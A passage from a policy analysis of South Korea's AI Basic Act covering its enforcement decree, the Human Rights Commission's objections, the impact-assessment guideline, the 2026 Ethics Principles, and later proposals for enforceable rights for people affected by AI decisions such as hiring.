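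Park and Chang therefore make the same criticism, though they hold opposite views of regulation. The technology trade association CCIA (2025) agreed with them about who should be responsible for a system, arguing that a deployer that substantially modifies a general-purpose system for a high-impact use should take on the developer's duties. It reasoned that whoever controls the final application can best manage its risks. This reasoning is sound, even though CCIA's members have an obvious interest in moving liability to their customers.

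Job applicants have some protection under the Personal Information Protection Act, which lets people refuse a fully automated decision that significantly affects their rights, or demand an explanation of it. The ministry's guideline on high-impact AI, issued on 22 January 2026, also covers hiring only when it is fully automated. An employer whose staff approve each ranking without much thought could therefore fall outside both. The ministry acknowledged that few systems apart from highly autonomous cars currently qualified as high-impact, and presented the rules as preparation for future risks.

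### The Commission's eight points

The formal notice of the decree came in November 2025. The Asia Business Daily's *Enforcement Decree of AI Basic Act Open for Public Comment* gives a 40-day comment period from 12 November to 22 December. Korean civil society organisations' joint statement of 29 December, *The government must accept the National Human Rights Commission of Korea's recommendations*, dates the notice to 16 November, but only the earlier date fits a 40-day period ending on 22 December.

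Lee (2025) reported in *Draft decree for AI Basic Act spark backlash over limited scope* that civil society called the regulation "virtually non-existent" while industry said it would "hinder AI competitiveness". Both complaints had some basis, since the ministry had shifted duties from the users of AI to its suppliers.

The Commission published its opinion on 21 December, a day before comments closed. The joint statement lists its eight points.

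| Subject | Draft decree | Commission's proposal |
|---|---|---|
| High-impact fields | No further definition of the fields | Define them concretely and include at least systems that other countries ban, such as emotion recognition at work and school |
| Affected persons | No protection for them among operators' duties | Add provisions for people such as job applicants, patients and loan applicants |
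| Defence and security | Heads of the intelligence service, defence ministry and police designate exempt systems | Restrict exemptions and have the presidential AI committee deliberate on them |
| Safety duties for very large systems | Apply from 10²⁶ training operations | Apply from 10²⁵ |
| Records and cooperation | Keep documents for five years; make efforts to cooperate | Keep them for ten years; a binding duty to cooperate |
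| Impact assessment | No repeat before a major change of function | Verify the system's purpose, repeat before such a change, and let public bodies request the documents |
| Investigations | Exceptions that the Act does not authorise | Delete them |
| Expertise | No balanced place for human rights experts | Include them on the presidential committee and in assessments and guideline-writing |

The point about investigations has the strongest legal basis, because a decree should fill in an Act rather than create exceptions to it. Repeating assessments would clearly be useful in hiring, where a company might assess a program that checks whether forms are complete and later add a function that ranks candidates. Applicants would then learn nothing about the ranking from the original assessment.

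Keeping records for ten years may be reasonable. In the Lee Luda case, the court ordered compensation four years and eight months after the launch, and an appeal or a slower case could easily outlast a five-year limit.

The computing threshold matters less to a rejected job applicant, because the employer is unlikely to be using one of the world's largest models. The threshold is measured in the number of operations used to train a system. The ministry's figure, 10²⁶, followed an American standard and was ten times the Commission's. No Korean model had reached it, so in practice it applied to no Korean developer. Park names only a few American systems, such as recent versions of GPT and Grok, as likely to exceed it.

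Chang also objected that the draft confined the assessment to matters such as privacy and discrimination and left out social rights, including the rights to work and health. Chang complained that the ministry kept the budget and staff for assessments to itself and its agencies and shut out the Commission, which had released its own AI assessment tool in 2024. The ministry had given the guideline on impact assessment to one of those agencies, the Korea Information Society Development Institute.

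### The final decree and the grace period

The ministry held an explanatory session on 24 December, two days after comments closed. The civil society organisations suspected the session was mainly for industry, though they had no public record of the discussion. They urged the ministry to accept all eight points.

The ministry issued the final decree on 21 January 2026, a day before the Act took effect, and did not follow the Commission on at least three points. It kept the threshold at 10²⁶ and added the conditions that a system use state-of-the-art technology and that its risks be broad and significant. Operators' duties still protected users rather than affected persons. Park's list of uses from the high-impact guideline does not include emotion recognition at work or school. Publicly defending the rules, the ministry said it had kept to the "minimum necessary regulation" and called the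 Act a tool for managing risk.

Companies sought a three-year delay but received a one-year grace period on investigations and fines. The Act's duties apply during that year, but the ministry will investigate only significant cases, such as those involving loss of life or human rights abuses. An affected person can still file a report, and the ministry decides whether the case is serious enough to pursue.

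## 2026: the law in force and a second set of voluntary principles

On 22 January 2026, the day the AI Basic Act took effect, the ministry released a guideline on impact assessment, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Republic of Korea*. The Act calls only for companies to make efforts to assess high-impact AI, so the guideline is the best evidence of what the ministry expects from companies that make that effort.

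### How a company assesses its own product

A company first judges whether its product is high-impact. It can ask the ministry to confirm its judgment, and the ministry has 30 days to reply, or 60 in a complicated case. The lawyer Lee Keun-woo advises companies to record their reasons even when they decide their product is not high-impact, since otherwise they cannot prove they checked. A company that wrongly decides its product is not high-impact may never carry out the assessment.

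In the guideline, the South Korean government sets out the assessment in steps. The company describes the product and how it works, then lists the people it may affect directly, indirectly or unexpectedly. Next, the company writes scenarios, including unlikely ones, in which the product might harm someone's rights. For each right, it rates the harm's size, duration and likelihood on four-point scales and records what it is already doing about the risk.

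One worked example is an imaginary hiring service that collects applicants' documents and public social media posts and scores each applicant. Officials rated the possible harm to equality and freedom of occupation as high, long-lasting and moderately likely. Their suggested safeguards include excluding variables such as sex, region and university, and having personnel staff check the results. They gave the lowest rating on all three scales to the applicant's right to know how the software reached its result, because this right does not usually extend to a company's hiring decisions. In another example, about software that marks students' work, they rated harm to the same right as high and very likely.

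The hiring example contains no test results. A company could fill in the form the same way without running its software on past applications or comparing the pass rates of men and women.

The company may carry out the assessment itself or hire someone else. The Korea Information Society Development Institute, the ministry's agency for this work, offers advice and plans to provide sample reports. Nobody has to approve the result. The company may bring in outside experts, and it does not have to consult affected people. Keeping the records and publishing the results are also voluntary, but the ministry recommends both and notes that a public body may ask for the results before it buys.

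Neither the ministry nor the institute appears to have published a count of completed assessments. Companies have no duty to report them, so officials may not know the number.

### Which rights the assessment covers

Officials define fundamental rights broadly, as those listed in the Constitution and others that the Constitutional Court has derived from it. But they give companies a reference list, which a company without a constitutional lawyer will probably use instead. The list includes life, health, equality, privacy, property, expression, assembly, the right to know, and freedom of occupation, art and scholarship. It leaves out the rights to education, to social security and to organise in a union.

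This partly meets Yeo-Kyoung Chang's objection that the draft rules neglected social rights such as work and health. However, officials describe health as a right not to suffer physical harm, and occupation as a freedom to choose and practise a job. A company following the list would look for a misdiagnosis or a biased hiring program, but might not check whether a welfare agency's software had denied someone support.

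Officials also advise companies to leave human dignity out of their assessments, because in constitutional law it only supplements more specific rights and so doesn't help identify a particular harm. This is defensible as legal method, but the assessments then omit the value that comes first in both of the government's ethics texts.

### Who takes part

In an interview, Heinrich Böll Stiftung's *AI Governance and Information Rights. (Part 1)*, Chang also objects that the ministry did not consult the Commission or reflect its views at all, and that only the ministry and its agencies review rights assessments, in private.

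The guideline includes all three of the Commission's December 2025 requests on impact assessment in some form, though only as recommendations. The ministry gave the Commission no part in the process, even though the Commission probably has more experience of human rights work than an institute for telecommunications policy.

In late March 2026, environmental, women's, digital rights and other civil society groups formed the Civil Society Joint Action for Strengthening AI Accountability and Publicness (AI Civil Action). The coalition's main concern is the AI Basic Act. Chang argues that the government should treat AI as social policy, and cites a plan to put care robots in people's homes in which the health ministry had little say. Yang Seung-yeop (2025), a researcher at the Korea Labor Institute, had similarly found nothing on social security in the Act.

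The ministry does not appear to have answered the complaint about the Commission. It gave a partial answer on labour on 15 October 2026, during parliament's annual audit, when the lawmaker Kim Seon-min criticised a separate government survey of AI's social impact. The National Information Society Agency, which runs the survey, had planned to question workers as well as executives and personnel managers at 500 companies, but dropped the workers from the final design. Only one of the seven experts who reviewed the questions specialised in employment. Eom Yeol, head of AI policy at the Ministry of Science and ICT, promised a meeting in December to widen labour's participation. The survey is due to be published that month, so workers can probably influence only later ones.

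The same agency has eight staff working on high-impact AI, all of whom have other duties. It plans for high-impact AI to make up about 30% of their work. *고영향 AI 담당 8명 전원 겸직⋯NIA "증원 검토"* (최, 2026) lists support for impact assessments among the tasks the new system requires. The agency's president, Kim Hyung-chul, admitted that staffing was inadequate and said the agency would consider hiring more people.

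### The July 2026 decree amendment

On 14 July 2026 the government approved an amended enforcement decree that defines "AI-vulnerable" groups, according to MLex's *South Korea approves revised enforcement decree for Basic AI Act* (2026). The draft definition that Shin & Kim described in May covered disabled people, people aged 65 and over, welfare recipients, women who had interrupted their careers, job seekers, farmers and fishers, and employees of small companies outside the Seoul region. The Act gives these groups a say in AI policy, and the government may help them pay for AI products. DLA Piper's *Artificial Intelligence in South Korea* says the decree implements an amendment to the Act, passed by parliament, that also strengthened these groups' protection in impact assessments.

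The drafters added job seekers because people looking for work may lack access to expensive AI services. A job seeker could therefore get help paying for an AI subscription, but has no right under the Act to an explanation from an employer.

The amendment may also weaken the main incentive to carry out assessments. Under the draft, public bodies give priority to AI products in general, and an industry association can confirm that a product uses AI. A seller can therefore get priority without an assessment, although public bodies must still also give preference to assessed products when they buy high-impact AI.

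### The 2026 Ethics Principles

While the ministry was putting the Act into effect, it was replacing the 2020 Ethics Standards. Digital Today reported that a nine-member advisory committee and an eight-member drafting group worked on the new text from December 2025 to April 2026. The ministry released their draft on 28 May and accepted comments from 29 May until 8 July, a much longer comment period than in 2020.

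The May draft had six principles, none of them on accountability. By the time of a seminar on 14 August, the ministry had added accountability and reliability, and had replaced the trustworthiness of technology with sustainability as one of the three core values. The final text is dated 21 August. A meeting of science and technology ministers approved it, according to 정 (2026), *정부, 'AI 윤리원칙' 제정…인간중심성·안전성·신뢰성 등 7대 원칙 제시*.

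In the preface, the South Korean government describes the principles as a voluntary norm without legal force, issued under Article 27 of the AI Basic Act. An annex lists roles for suppliers, users, government and society, with a warning not to interpret them as new duties.

| | 2020 Ethics Standards | 2026 Ethics Principles |
|---|---|---|
| Core values | Human dignity, public good of society, purposiveness of technology | Human dignity, common good of society, sustainability of humanity |
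| Detailed headings | Ten requirements | Seven principles: human-centredness, privacy protection, fairness and inclusiveness, accountability, safety, reliability, transparency |
| Human rights | First of the ten requirements, with a reference to international human rights law | Part of the value of human dignity; the preface mentions international norms |
| Wording | 14 sentences with "must", 8 with "must make efforts to" | 1 sentence with "must", 8 calling for efforts, 11 plain statements of what people do |
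| After harm | Name a responsible party so as to minimise damage | Establish who is responsible and ensure effective relief |
| Conflicts between principles | No fixed priority | No fixed priority |
| Legal force | None | None |

The 2026 principles no longer give human rights their own heading, although the Commission had spent six years asking the government to give them more weight. The wording on fairness is also softer. All three sentences on it call only for efforts, whereas the 2020 text used "must" on bias. The wording on safety is firmer, and the passages on relief and explanation are more detailed. In the annex, for example, suppliers are to give people enough information to understand an important decision, object to it or ask for a review.

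The 2026 Ethics Principles also cover employers and hospitals better than the Act does. An employer that buys hiring software is a user under the principles, as it is under the ministry's reading of the Act, but the principles add that users should listen to the people their AI affects and understand the criteria behind an important decision before relying on it. The government has thus accepted in a voluntary text that the organisation using the software has responsibilities towards the affected person.

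### The case that compliance makes regulation unnecessary

Choi Woo-seok, a section chief in the ministry's AI safety and trust division, defended the voluntary approach at the August seminar. Money Today's *Draft of AI Ethics Principles Released* quotes him as saying that if people follow the principles properly, "there will be no need for additional regulatory measures". This is nearly true by definition, since the principles include preventing discrimination and compensating people for harm. His argument needs evidence that companies will follow them well enough without a legal duty.

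An unnamed industry official told The Korea Times that companies "obviously need to do" these things anyway, and that the principles would have little practical effect. If so, a legal duty to do the same things would add little more than paperwork and the risk of a fine for these companies.

The draft also called for companies to disclose training data, a question lawmakers had not settled. Kim Kyung-hoon, who leads AI safety at the internet company Kakao, feared that including this clause would influence future legislation. A version of it remains in the annex. Kakao treated the voluntary text as a possible first step towards regulation, while the ministry presented it as a way to avoid regulation.

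Choi Kyoung-jin, who directs an AI policy centre at Gachon University, called the principles a declaration of values and noted that nobody faces sanctions for ignoring them. He also said that ethical problems differ between services and need more concrete rules. He wants industries and companies to write those rules, so he was not arguing for a new statute.

The ministry plans to supply some of the detail through case guidance and self-checklists for particular sectors. It already issued self-checklists for the 2020 Ethics Standards in 2023, including versions for chatbots, writing tools and image recognition, as DLA Piper notes. Such lists may help a conscientious developer, but even a fully completed checklist does not show outsiders that a company behaves well.

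Better evidence would come from records that outsiders could check. For hiring software, these could include the share of products that companies have assessed, the pass rates of men and women, how many rejected applicants asked for an explanation, and how often employers then changed their decisions. Comparing companies that adopted the principles with those that did not would help show whether the principles made a difference. A low number of complaints would prove little, because many applicants do not know that software scored them.

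No one appears to collect this evidence. The government has promised to review the 2026 Ethics Principles regularly, but only to update the text, not to inspect companies. The annex gives government and society the task of investigating whether AI causes discrimination in areas such as employment, welfare and policing, but names no agency to do it. The survey of 500 companies might supply some of the evidence, though only from managers, and the draft budget would cut its funding by 14% to 430 million won in 2027.

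That sum is small even within the 2027 budget for AI safety and trust, which is 27.4 billion won. The government plans to spend more than 6 trillion won on AI performance and infrastructure, according to 이데일리's *與이주희 "AI 가속페달만 밟나" 질타…과기부, 12월 안전대책 발표(종합)* (2026). Outside researchers cannot easily fill the gap. Chang says in Heinrich Böll Stiftung's *AI Governance and Information Rights. (Part 3)* that these researchers struggle to get information from large technology companies and that research funding favours industrial promotion.

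Choi Woo-seok's argument also depends on companies believing that they will be regulated if they behave badly. They have less reason to believe this because, without evidence, the ministry would find it hard to tell that voluntary compliance had failed.

### Rights that people could enforce

Lawmakers have gone further on AI in public bodies. The law on AI and data in public administration, an amended version of an older data statute, took effect on 28 August 2026. According to ZDNet Korea's *공공기관도 AI로 정책 결정…책임은 누가 지나* (2026), the law introduces an impact assessment for public sector AI that covers fundamental rights. It also makes a public body responsible for any decision in which it uses AI. A public corporation should therefore find it harder to answer a rejected job applicant by saying that a supplier's program produced the score.

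Parliament's research service criticised the law's wide exemptions from assessment. It also said that assessment takes place mainly before a public body introduces a system, with too little checking for errors and bias afterwards. It recommended that the law include a procedure for staff to review and correct AI judgements, and another for people to object and ask for reconsideration. The Electronic Times reported that speakers at an administrative law conference on 1 September also called for explanations and a way to object.

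The next day, Cha Ji-ho of the Democratic Party and eleven other lawmakers introduced a bill that would create such rights. According to ZDNet Korea, people could demand an explanation of an AI judgement, object to it, have it reconsidered and seek relief for harm. A new subcommittee would investigate violations and issue corrective orders, a power the Commission lacks.

The bill would give affected people much of what the AI Basic Act left out, but mostly after a decision has gone wrong. It also provides for a conformity assessment of high-risk systems before use. Such an assessment normally checks a system against set standards and does not necessarily involve asking affected people what could go wrong. The bill covers fields such as labour and finance, but its sponsors present it as a special law on public services and citizens' rights, so it may do little for someone rejected by a private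 employer's software.

Officials discussed similar concerns at a conference in Seoul on 4 December, organised by the European Union's delegation, the Canadian embassy and Seoul National University. Kumar (2026) reports in *EU, Korea call for stronger human rights safeguards in AI era* that they called for stronger oversight, clearer accountability and effective remedies. The EU ambassador, Ugo Astuto, argued for stricter rules where risks are greater, but said regulation should not stifle innovation. Shin Hee-sun of South Korea's Foreign Ministry warned about AI surveillance and automated hiring, and said more autonomous machines could make it harder to establish who is responsible for harm.

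Shin's ministry does not write the country's AI rules, so her remarks do not commit the science ministry to anything. 이데일리 reported that the science ministry plans to announce its own AI safety measures in December.
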